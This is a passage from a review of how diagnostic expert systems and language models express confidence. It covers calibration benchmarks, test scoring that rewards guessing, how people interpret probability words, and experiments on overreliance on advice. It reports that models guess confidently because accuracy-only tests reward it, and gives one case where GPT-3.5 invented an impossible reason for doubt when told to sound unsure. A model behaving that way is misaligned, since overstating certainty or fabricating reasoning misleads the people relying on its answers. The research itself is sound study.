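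Because the weights are logarithms, the program can simply add them up. In this invented example, each point doubles the odds and each minus point halves them:

| Entry | Points |
|---|---|
| 20 percent of similar patients have an ulcer (odds of 1 to 4) | -2 |
| Pain wakes the patient at night (4 times as common with an ulcer) | +2 |
| Food relieves the pain (twice as common) | +1 |
| The patient is under 30 (half as common) | -1 |
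| Total (odds of 1 to 1, or 50 percent) | 0 |

This layout shows the starting probability separately from the updates and lets a doctor see whether a total of 50 percent comes from strong evidence on both sides or from very little evidence. Because the total converts to a probability, a hospital can also group patients by total and count how many in each group had ulcers.

The 1984 paper also covers logistic discrimination, a statistical method that estimates all the weights together from patient records. It divides the weight between findings that usually occur together, so it avoids the double counting of simple Bayes.

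INTERNIST-1's points had no such conversion. In 1994, Berner and colleagues compared its successor, QMR, with three other programs, Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel, in *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems*. Ten expert clinicians prepared summaries of 105 difficult cases from real patients, and each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses for every case, as did the experts. Berner and colleagues scored the lists on several measures, and no program came first on all of them.

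A researcher can count how often the correct diagnosis comes first on a ranked list or appears on it at all. But no outcome could show that a score of 140 points was too high, because nobody has said how often a diagnosis with that score should be correct. A researcher could estimate this afterward by grouping cases by score and counting successes, but 105 cases are too few. Five equal groups would have 21 cases each, and an 80 percent success rate in a group that small is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way. Patients with more recorded findings also tend to get higher totals in a system that adds points, so the same score might mean different things for different patients.

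The choice of cases matters even for programs that give percentages. A program that is perfectly calibrated on ordinary patients will probably look overconfident on cases selected for their difficulty. Many tests of language models have the same bias, because test writers look for questions that models tend to get wrong.

### Token probabilities before and after training

Language models start out fairly well calibrated, at least by one measure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints a comparison based on four-option multiple-choice questions from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. After pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, the probability GPT-4 assigned to an option closely matched how often that option was correct. The match was much worse after reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to produce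 responses that earn high ratings.

Kalai and colleagues explain that pretraining has this effect because it rewards the model for giving high probability to text that occurs. Suppose the model assigns a total of 60 percent to a class of continuations that make up only 50 percent of real text. Scaling those probabilities down a little would improve its predictions, so further training tends to do that. Reinforcement learning has a different goal, which does not keep the probabilities in line with frequencies. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites later work by Xie and colleagues that supports this account. They found that models trained to imitate examples tend toward calibrated confidence, while several common methods of training with rewards produce overconfidence.

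Token probabilities are unusually well suited to the GPT-4 comparison because each answer is a single letter, with no alternative wordings to account for. Many companies withhold token probabilities, so most recent tests ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

### Stated confidence in current models

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, with helping to show that models can express calibrated confidence if the prompt is right. *ConfidenceBench* tests 15 more recent models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question three times, giving a probability from 0 to 100 with each answer. The questions involve spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, particular words in well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the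 color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25 percent confidence gets a Brier score of .1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at .103 each, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at .367. Flash-Lite stated either about 25 percent or more than 80 percent confidence for nearly every answer.

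ffrench-Constant and colleagues also tested one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question and scored .105. They conclude that the best models can match or exceed the human baseline. The accuracy figures suggest a different reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7 percent of the questions correctly and the volunteer 70.5 percent. If each had stated that overall rate for every question, the model would have scored .143 and the volunteer .208. The volunteer's confidence therefore did much more to separate right answers from wrong ones, while the model's score owed more to knowing the answers. One volunteer can't stand for people in general, but the example shows why a low Brier score alone is weak evidence of good calibration.

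Forecasting is harder. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Expected calibration errors ranged from .120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to .395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. About 40 percent of the events happened, so a forecaster who answered "40 percent" every time would have had a Brier score of .24 (lower is better). Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat that, with about .23. GPT-5.2 scored about .43, worse than the .25 it would have scored by always answering "50 percent."

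Extra reasoning seems to help with some questions and hurt with others. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's score improved from .141 at low reasoning effort to .117 at the standard setting and .121 at the high one (lower is better). Careful work can solve a spatial puzzle or a calculation, but more thought about a future event may only produce more arguments for a guess, which a model might treat as evidence.

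*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested how well ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra could estimate its percentage chance of settling each of 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model substantially overestimated its chances but had some success in picking out the more promising conjectures. A mathematician could sensibly use its ranking to decide which conjectures to try first, while ignoring the percentages.

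Sometimes confidence also fails to rank answers by accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested whether six leading models could tell the age of a text's author. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so a high number was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. This was a single unusual task, but it shows that a model can produce confident percentages for something it can't judge at all.

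None of these tests focuses on medicine. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that calibration varies considerably between fields, so a doctor should not assume that a model's score of .103 on puzzles and arithmetic applies to its diagnoses. As with the Leeds program, someone would have to check the model's percentages on patients like the doctor's own.

### Agreement between answers

A user who can't rely on a model's stated confidence can ask the question again and compare the answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and judged whether its two answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and declined to answer if they weren't. The percentages below were calculated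 from the published scores.

| Model | Correct, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Correct, with agreement | Wrong, with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Requiring two matching answers removed many more wrong answers than correct ones. Among the answers GPT-5 gave, the check raised accuracy from about 53 percent to 75 percent. Even with the check, more than a third of Claude Opus 4.5's answers were wrong.

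The studies of token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement used different models and questions, so their results can't establish which signal is best.

### Why language models guess

The agreement check also lowered every model's accuracy, by between 3 and 13 points. Kalai and colleagues consider the way tests are scored a central reason why false answers persist. Pretraining can be expected to produce some errors, because a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from general patterns. By their analysis, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. They give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right has a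 higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the 2025 paper were scored this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting ignorance.

The Leeds group had scored its program in the same way. When the doctors could not agree on the findings for two patients, the program gave no diagnosis. The group described this as failing safe but counted both cases as errors, so guessing could have raised the program's score but not lowered it.

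OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a companion article to the paper, compares two models on the SimpleQA benchmark. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 percent of the questions correctly and 75 percent wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. Scored on accuracy alone, the older model ranks higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

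Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance how much a wrong answer will cost. Suppose it should answer only if its chance of being right, p, is greater than some threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 - t) points. The expected score for answering is

p - (1 - p) × t / (1 - t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For a model that is 80 percent sure of its answer, this gives:

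| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | .8 |
| 50% | 1 | .6 |
| 75% | 3 | .2 |
| 90% | 9 | -1.0 |

The model should answer in the first three cases and decline in the last. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, which would really set it at 67 percent. The 2026 version has 3.)

In the 2026 experiment, with a penalty of 1 for each error, GPT-5's average score rose from .05 to .18 when the prompt explained the scoring, and to .30 when the model also used the agreement check. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, even when the prompt explained the scoring. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question, so they were still badly overconfident.

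The argument explains why a model answers when it should decline. It explains less about why a model states 95 percent confidence instead of 40, since a test that ignores stated confidence doesn't reward exaggerating it. Training that rewards confident-sounding responses may explain that better. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to training, suggesting that the systems that rate responses can favor length and confidence over accuracy. The pressure from test scores also can't be overwhelming, because OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored slightly lower on accuracy than its predecessor.

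A rule for grading tests doesn't automatically make a good training signal, so it was unclear whether the proposal would also work as a training method. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that models of several sizes can learn to follow a stated threshold. The method needed specially designed rewards, introduced on a schedule, to keep training stable.

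Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify how sure a model should be before it answers, so a test that always does so differs from ordinary use. They also acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess", which users often want.

Even a perfectly calibrated number may not help the person who receives it. In *ConfidenceBench*, the models gave their probabilities in a format meant for software, and the doctors at Leeds did not see the program's percentages while treating the 304 patients. Such records can't show whether readers would understand "80 percent" as intended, get a stronger impression from the confident wording around it, or change a decision because of it.

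## Surveys and reading experiments: how people understood expressions of confidence

The builders of early expert systems asked users little about the numbers and phrases the programs used to express confidence. MYCIN's records, for instance, include no test of how doctors interpreted them. The closest evidence comes from a survey of what doctors wanted from such programs, and from research by psychologists and medical researchers on how people interpret words such as "likely".

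### What doctors asked for

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports a survey of 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980 (90 percent of the physicians registered). The other 61 were Stanford faculty and local doctors who answered a mailed questionnaire (41 percent of the 149 who received it). Almost half of the 146 had no experience with computers.

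The physicians rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do, on a scale from -2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). These are some of the averages:

| A consultation program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | .99 |
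| display common sense | .75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | .64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | -.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | -.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | -.80 |

The doctors put explanation first, and on average they did not demand that a program's diagnoses always be right. They disagreed a good deal on this second point, though, with a standard deviation of 1.31, so a fair number of them probably did want a program that never got a diagnosis wrong.

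A doctor who accepts that a program will sometimes be wrong needs some way of telling when. Yet none of the survey's 15 statements addressed whether or how a program should state its confidence. Teach and Shortliffe had tried to cover the design issues that experts in medical computing were considering, so the omission suggests that few of those experts saw this as an issue. Teach and Shortliffe did conclude that doctors would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, but they inferred this from answers to statements about other things.

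The survey also measured preferences, which don't show comprehension. A doctor can value an explanation and still misread it, as MYCIN's users could easily have done when an explanation described an organism's identity as "known" at a certainty factor of .29. The sample was also unusual, and Teach and Shortliffe admit in a footnote that they can't generalize with certainty to physicians across the country, although they write in their recommendations that there is no reason to expect a national survey to turn out very differently.

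### How doctors read probability words

Medical researchers had meanwhile begun to ask doctors what percentages they attached to common expressions of probability. An early example is Bryant and Norman's *Expressions of Probability* (1980), a one-page letter to a medical journal. *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (Kong, Barnett, Mosteller and colleagues, 1986) asked physicians, medical students and other medical professionals to put percentages on 12 expressions for the chance that a patient with an unnamed disease would have a given symptom. The three groups' median answers were almost the same.

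O'Brien (1989), in *Words or numbers?*, gave 23 expressions to British general practitioners and asked them to imagine telling a patient how likely a drug was to cause a headache. Fifty-six replied, and O'Brien left out four who had apparently misunderstood, since they rated "certain" below 10 percent and "never" above 90. O'Brien also reprints averages from the two earlier studies, which allows a comparison:

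| Expression | O'Brien: median | O'Brien: middle half of answers | Kong and colleagues: median | Bryant and Norman: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 95% | 90-100% | 99% | 95% |
| Almost certain | 90% | 90-95% | 94% | |
| Probable | 75% | 60-80% | 70% | 77% |
| Likely | 70% | 60-80% | 70% | 73% |
| Significant chance | 60% | 23-70% | | |
| Possible | 25% | 20-40% | 20% | 47% |
| Unlikely | 13% | 10-20% | 11% | 20% |

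(O'Brien's text gives 67 percent for Kong and colleagues' "likely", while the table gives 70.)

Apart from "possible", the averages agree well, though individual doctors agree much less. For "significant chance", a quarter of them answered 23 percent or lower and another quarter 70 percent or higher. The doctors seemed to know which expressions were open to different readings. When O'Brien asked them to rate how much each one varied in meaning, their ratings closely followed the actual spread of the answers (a rank correlation of .86).

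How encouraging these results are depends on whether agreement between averages or between individuals matters more. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, compiled averages for 52 expressions from 20 studies and found only modest variation for most of them, again with "possible" as an exception. They proposed giving the words official meanings. However, a patient's own doctor may use a word to mean something far from the average.

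The psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten spent years studying how readers differ in interpreting phrases about probability. In *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995), written with builders of artificial intelligence systems in mind, they argue that a phrase means a range of probabilities, even to one person. When researchers asked people for the lowest and highest probability a phrase could mean, the typical range was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible".

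Researchers measured how well a phrase fits different probabilities by showing people pairs of wheels of chance and asking which one the phrase described better. For about two thirds of people, "unlikely" fitted some low probability best and became less suitable on either side of it. For a quarter, it fitted better the closer the probability was to zero. People in the two groups could agree that a 15 percent risk is unlikely and still disagree about whether the word suits a risk of 1 percent. People also differ in the words they choose. In one experiment, 20 people used 111 different phrases to describe 11 probabilities.

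### How context changes the meaning

The same person also reads the same word differently in different settings. The US National Weather Service allowed forecasters to use "chance" in rain forecasts only for probabilities of 30 to 50 percent. Wallsten and colleagues gave weather forecasters the word in medical sentences. On average, the forecasters read a "chance" that a twisted ankle was sprained, which is common, as 39 percent, and a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot as 18 percent. If people who use an official scale at work don't apply it elsewhere, a table of definitions in a program's manual is unlikely to change how users read the words. Some builders of expert systems defined their terms anyway. MILORD, a medical diagnosis program, expressed uncertainty through nine terms, each with a defined range.

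The forecasters were combining the word with their own estimate of how common the event was. For a program like MYCIN, whether this is a mistake depends on what the phrase expresses, which the doctor had no way of knowing. If "suggestive evidence" describes a belief update, a doctor should end up with a lower probability for a rare organism than for a common one. If it describes a belief, it already includes the prior, and a doctor who lowers it for a rare organism counts the rarity twice.

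The danger of an outcome may also affect how readers interpret expressions of confidence. According to Wallsten and Budescu, Weber and Hilton found in 1990 that people read a phrase as a higher probability when it described a more serious medical outcome. A study of cancer patients found no such difference between death and illness. The effect is also hard to isolate because serious conditions tend to be rarer. MYCIN's rule writers sometimes raised a rule's certainty factor because an organism was dangerous, and if readers then adjusted it upward for the same reason, they would be counting the danger twice.

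### "Suggestive" and "strongly suggestive"

O'Brien's 23 expressions don't include either of the phrases MYCIN used most, so the results apply to those phrases only by analogy. MYCIN used "suggestive evidence" for everything from .4 to just under .8. If a doctor took those figures as percentages, this one phrase would cover five expressions with different medians among the general practitioners: "moderate risk" (40), "reasonable chance" (50), "significant chance" (60), "likely" (70) and "probable" (75). "Strongly suggestive" would range from "most likely" (80) to "certain" (95).

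Readers would also disagree about what the words meant. If they differed over "suggestive" as much as over "significant chance", one doctor in four would put the probability of the organism at about 23 percent or less, and another at 70 percent or more. The number in parentheses would narrow this range, but only if doctors read .7 as 70 percent, which was often wrong. Unlike "likely", which describes the event, "suggestive" describes the evidence, so a doctor can find the evidence for something quite suggestive and still consider it improbable.

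In the meningitis consultation, MYCIN also listed four organisms under the heading "most likely". O'Brien's doctors gave "most likely" a median of 80 percent, with the middle half of answers between 67 and 86. Four rival explanations for one infection can't all have a probability of 80 percent. A careful reader would take the heading to mean "the most probable of the candidates", some of which could have a probability of 30 percent or less.

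When the evidence went against an organism, MYCIN kept the same phrase and negated the verb. This avoided pairing "likely" with "unlikely", which are not mirror images. In O'Brien's study, the probabilities for the two words add up to 83 percent, not 100. Mosteller and Youtz offer a rough rule that a negation or a "very" halves the distance to the end of the scale. "Likely" at 70 percent is 30 points from certainty, so "very likely" should be about 85 percent and "unlikely" about 15. A program that printed "unlikely" for a 30 percent chance would make the event sound only half as probable as it was.

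### Words, numbers or both

Wallsten and Budescu describe a survey of 442 students in which 65 percent preferred to express uncertainty in words, but 70 percent preferred to receive it in numbers. Thirty-five percent held both preferences, and almost nobody preferred to express uncertainty in numbers and receive it in words.

People who preferred words to numbers had sensible reasons. They found words easier, more natural and more personal. Words also show that an opinion is vague, which a number alone hides. This is an advantage for a program like MYCIN, whose certainty factors could sort hypotheses into only about four groups.

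The best argument for numbers is that two people who read "70 percent" at least start from the same figure. Someone can also check it against outcomes later. Patients may need numbers more than doctors do. The University of Oregon's *When doctors skip the numbers, patients may misjudge health risks* reports that a group of researchers and clinicians found that patients often overestimate risks described only in words. The group urges doctors to include the figures.

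Readers treat even numerical forecasts as somewhat inexact. When experimenters asked people for the highest and lowest values that someone else's numerical forecast could mean, they gave a range, though a narrower one than for words. This may partly explain why words and numbers led to decisions of about equal quality in most of the betting experiments that Wallsten and Budescu review. The format also makes little difference to the person making the estimate. Witteman, Renooij and Koele found in *Medicine in words and numbers* that general practitioners gave much the same assessments on a scale of words, a scale of numbers and a scale with both, although their preferences among the scales varied with experience.

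Giving both a phrase and a numerical range, such as "likely (60 to 80 percent)", seems best for most readers. The phrase is easy to understand, the numbers limit how much readers' interpretations can differ, and the width of the range shows how imprecise the estimate is. MYCIN's explanations paired phrases with numbers decades ago, as in "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)", but the numbers had no agreed meaning.

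### What readers infer from a language model's answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question and a language model's answer with an explanation, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. MYCIN's doctors were never tested this way. Participants could not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. The 301 participants were ordinary American adults, and each judged answers to 40 difficult multiple-choice questions or 40 trivia questions.

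In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual style. Readers generally thought the answers to the multiple-choice questions were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. When one correct and one incorrect answer were compared at random, the model's internal confidence was higher for the correct one 75 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the model. Readers' confidence was higher for the correct one only 59 or 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50. The models' internal confidence was therefore a useful indicator of whether an answer was correct, but their explanations conveyed very little of that information to readers.

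In the second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and made the answers long, short or just that one sentence. Readers were more confident in an answer when the phrase expressed more certainty. Longer answers also raised readers' confidence, but didn't make them any better at spotting errors. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

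Steyvers and colleagues then examined what happened when the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when the model's probability was low. Both gaps narrowed, as readers' confidence came closer to the models' real accuracy and they got better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But each participant had seen phrases unrelated to the model's confidence, and the researchers afterward kept only the judgments where the two happened to agree. No participant was given a matched set of answers. In a real system with reliable phrases, readers might learn to rely on them more, or stop noticing them.

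Another problem with the method is that the model may make up a reason for doubt to go with the phrase. In one published example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Some of the drop in readers' confidence may therefore come from bad arguments rather than from "I am not sure". A system that worked this way would mislead people about the subject in order to inform them about its confidence.

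### Whether a model's hedges match its uncertainty

The researchers chose the hedges in that experiment, so it doesn't show whether a model's own hedges deserve attention. Researchers call a hedge faithful if its strength matches the model's internal uncertainty. If a model has thoroughly learned a false date and states it as definite, the statement is faithful but wrong. MYCIN was designed so that its phrases matched its internal uncertainty.

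For several years, the evidence suggested that language models hedged too little. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that models in public use tended not to express uncertainty even when they were wrong. The human preference data used to train models was biased against hedged text. When people compare two answers, they seem to reward the one that sounds certain, even if they say they want to know when a machine is unsure.

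One remedy closely resembles MYCIN's table. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) estimates a model's confidence in each statement by checking it against other answers from the same model, then assigns a hedge from a fixed list. MYCIN's programmers chose their own cutoffs, but this method takes them from a review of how people read 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". These cutoffs account for the average reader, but not for differences between readers or contexts.

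Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. They had GPT-5 mini write answers with many different hedges in seven languages, and asked native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence each answer conveyed. They also tested 23 openly available models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language and compared four signals of confidence with the models' accuracy. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across ten repeated answers, hedges as people read them, and finally stated percentages. Some of the models' expressions of confidence fell below 25 percent on questions with four options, where a blind guess has a 25 percent chance of being right.

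Asking for a hedge also seemed to make the token probabilities less accurate. They were off by .11 on average when the model only chose an option, and by .28 when it also had to express its confidence in words. When several mid-sized models answered freely, without options, both measures were very poor, though hedges did slightly better, with an average error of .49 compared with .54 for token probabilities. An error of .49 means that the confidence a reader would take from the wording was typically about 49 percentage points away from the success rate. The measure slightly overstates this gap, because it counts some of a phrase's vagueness as error, but that can't explain a gap this large.

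These models were small by current standards, with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Calibration improved with size, so the leading commercial models may well do better. Terranova and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that models' hedges did not reliably reflect their underlying certainty.

A hedge that accurately reflects a model's confidence still fails if readers interpret it as more or less confident. GPT-5 mini wrote phrases for four levels of confidence, and readers' interpretations of each level differed between languages. Italian and Hindi speakers found the least confident phrases more confident than most other speakers did, while Japanese speakers found the most confident phrases less confident. The phrases were different in each language, so these differences could come from the model's choice of words or from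 readers' habits.

The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on some of the human ratings and had it predict the rest. Its predictions missed people's average reading by 18 points, compared with 7.5 points for looking up the most similar phrases in the collection. The collection had only 560 phrases, which is little training data, but the comparison suggests that being able to produce a hedge doesn't guarantee that a model interprets it as people do.

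### From single phrases to fluent paragraphs

Nearly all the research on doctors used lists of isolated phrases, while chatbot users read whole paragraphs. Chatbot users almost certainly disagree about what such phrases mean too, and probably more than the doctors did. *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995), the longer version of their review, describes a study in which political forecasters put numbers on 14 expressions, first from a list and then in paragraphs from their own organization's reports. They disagreed more about most of the expressions in the paragraphs. One explanation is that they judged the events for themselves instead of only interpreting the words. The same review cites a study in which physicians agreed more closely on such phrases than parents of young children did, so figures from doctors may understate how much the public disagrees.

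People may misjudge confidence in a different direction when they read an explanation instead of a single phrase. When they received a forecast as a single phrase, they tended to read it as closer to 50 percent than the forecaster had intended. The readers in Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment mostly erred toward too much confidence, at least on the multiple-choice questions. Explanations give reasons, which persuade even people who can't check them. Those participants knew little about the subjects, and after reading GPT-3.5's answers they got 51 percent of the questions right themselves, about the same as the model's 52 percent. A doctor who read "suggestive evidence" for an organism could at least compare it with the patient and with years of training.

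Longer text also makes it unclear what a hedge applies to. MYCIN attached each phrase to one conclusion of one rule. A chatbot's reply about a drug might open with "I'm not completely certain, but" and then give a dose, three side effects and an interaction with another medicine. The doubt could apply to any of them. Readers may ignore a correct warning because they apply the hedge to everything, or accept a wrong dose because they take the hedge for politeness.

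## Controlled experiments: when users followed wrong advice

A doctor can understand what "80 percent" means and still follow wrong advice. Researchers study such decisions by giving people advice, some of it wrong, and recording when they accept it. Overreliance means following a machine's wrong advice when one's own judgment, or a check, would have been better. Underreliance means rejecting a machine's correct advice when one's own judgment is wrong.

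### Measuring reliance

Suppose a diagnostic aid is right about 80 of 100 patients. A doctor working alone is right about 70, including 12 that the aid gets wrong. The other numbers follow from these:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 58 | 12 |
| Doctor wrong | 22 | 8 |

A doctor who always follows the aid gets 80 patients right. A doctor who follows it only when it is right gets 92, which is the aid's 80 plus the 12 that only the doctor got right. The doctor and the aid are both wrong about the last 8 patients, so choosing between their answers can't help there.

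How the doctor uses the aid matters only for the 34 patients about whom exactly one of them is right. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measure reliance on such cases alone, with a pair of rates taken from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is the share of the 22 patients for whom the doctor switches to the aid's correct answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of the 12 for whom the doctor keeps a correct answer that the aid contradicts. Ideally both would be 100 percent. If the doctor never changes an answer on which both agree, the total is

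correct = 58 + 22 × relative AI reliance + 12 × relative self-reliance

| How the doctor uses the aid | Corrections accepted (of 22) | Own right answers kept (of 12) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 12 | 70 |
| Always follows it | 22 | 0 | 80 |
| Distrusts it | 11 | 11 | 80 |
| Judges it fairly well | 18 | 8 | 84 |
| Follows it only when it is right | 22 | 12 | 92 |

Two of these doctors score 80 for opposite reasons. One gives up every correct answer that the aid contradicts, and the other rejects half of the aid's corrections. An experiment that reported only accuracy would show the same improvement for both, from 70 to 80.

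Counting harmful changes as a share of all cases can also mislead. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with an AI system's help. They corrected 477 wrong diagnoses and became less accurate in 32 readings, or 0.6 percent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 assisted estimates of whether tumor cells made up more than 25 percent of a tissue sample. Correct advice led the experts to fix 29 errors, while wrong advice led them to abandon 38 correct answers, or about 7 percent of the 560 estimates. The lower percentage in the lung trial doesn't prove that its pathologists were more careful, because an aid that is rarely wrong gives its users few chances to accept bad advice. The harmful share can be tiny even if they accept nearly every mistake the aid makes.

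These measures require people to answer before they see the advice. Someone who has committed to an answer may be less willing to adopt the machine's answer than someone who sees it first, as chatbot users often do. Other experiments avoid this by randomly assigning people to receive correct advice, wrong advice or none, and comparing the groups. They can show that wrong advice lowers accuracy on average, but not which answers a person would have gotten right alone.

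### The cost of weighing advice

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, showed that users who consider each piece of advice and accept it only if it looks sound can do worse than they would with no aid. In their example, the aid alone is right 70 percent of the time and the user alone 60 percent. The user thinks about each recommendation and accepts half of them, but can't tell the good ones from the bad. After rejecting one, the user has less time left to solve the problem and is right only 40 percent of the time. Together they are right 55 percent of the time (.5 × .7 + .5 × .4), less often than either would be alone.

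The result improves if the user can spot some mistakes. A user who accepts 70 percent of the correct advice and 30 percent of the wrong advice scores .66. That beats working alone, though always accepting the aid's advice would still be better. Lehner and colleagues then consider an aid that is right only 55 percent of the time but whose mistakes are easy to recognize, so the user accepts 90 percent of its correct advice and 10 percent of its wrong advice. This user scores .68, slightly better than with the more accurate aid.

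This is a good theoretical argument for showing uncertainty. Lehner and colleagues suggested that an aid could flag recommendations that were based on incomplete data or would change if its assumptions changed slightly. But their figures are illustrations, and the argument depends heavily on the drop from 60 to 40 percent. A doctor with plenty of time might lose nothing by considering the advice first.

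Users also gain less from an aid that fails on the same cases they do. The user who scores .66 would score only .61 if they were right only on cases the aid also got right. Lehner and colleagues called this effect small, but their comparison also raised the user's accuracy from 40 to 60 percent, which hid most of the effect.

### Explanations: acceptance and accuracy

The physicians Teach and Shortliffe surveyed wanted explanations most. Later experiments tested how explanations affected users, but few measured both whether users accepted the advice and whether they should have.

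Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had 20 practicing auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system. The system offered three types of explanation: a trace of the steps it had followed, much like MYCIN's answer to HOW; a justification of the reasons behind a step; and a description of its overall strategy. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justifications had the largest effect. The experiment measured persuasion, so it can't show whether the auditors made better decisions. Ye and Johnson expected similar results in other fields where nobody can readily verify a decision, which is also where users would find it hardest to notice that a persuasive explanation supported a wrong conclusion.

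*Explanation of Probabilistic Inference* (Elsaesser, 1987) found that automatic explanations of Bayesian reasoning improved inexperienced users' understanding. *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (Suermondt and Cooper, 1993) also examined users' diagnoses. The study used ALARM, a belief network of 37 variables that calculated the probabilities of emergencies during anesthesia. Another program, INSITE, explained ALARM's results by showing which findings supported or opposed a conclusion and how each had affected it.

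Six residents and seven medical students each assessed ten written cases. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses on their own, then consulted ALARM and revised the list. Each person had INSITE's explanations for half of the cases, which gave 65 assessments with explanations and 65 without.

| Change after consulting ALARM | Without explanations (of 65) | With explanations (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
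| Wrong diagnoses became a larger share of the list | 6 | 0 |
| User added at least one new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| User acted more confidently | 19 | 31 |
| User acted less confidently | 10 | 4 |

The explanations seem to have helped users make sense of probabilities that might otherwise have surprised them. Users were also more critical of the network when they could see how it worked, rating it too simple for the case in 24 of the assessments with explanations and 14 of those without. Suermondt and Cooper call this difference significant, but at the .10 level, which is looser than the usual .05. The sample was also small, and the statistical tests treated ten assessments by one person as if ten people had made them.

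A larger problem for studying overreliance is that ALARM's leading diagnosis was correct in every case. Suermondt and Cooper chose such cases to avoid misleading anyone. Agreeing with the computer more often therefore always made people more accurate, so an explanation that merely persuaded them would have improved accuracy as much as one that helped them think. Suermondt and Cooper recognized this and left open whether explaining a wrong conclusion would expose the error or create false confidence in it.

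### Wrong advice from expert systems

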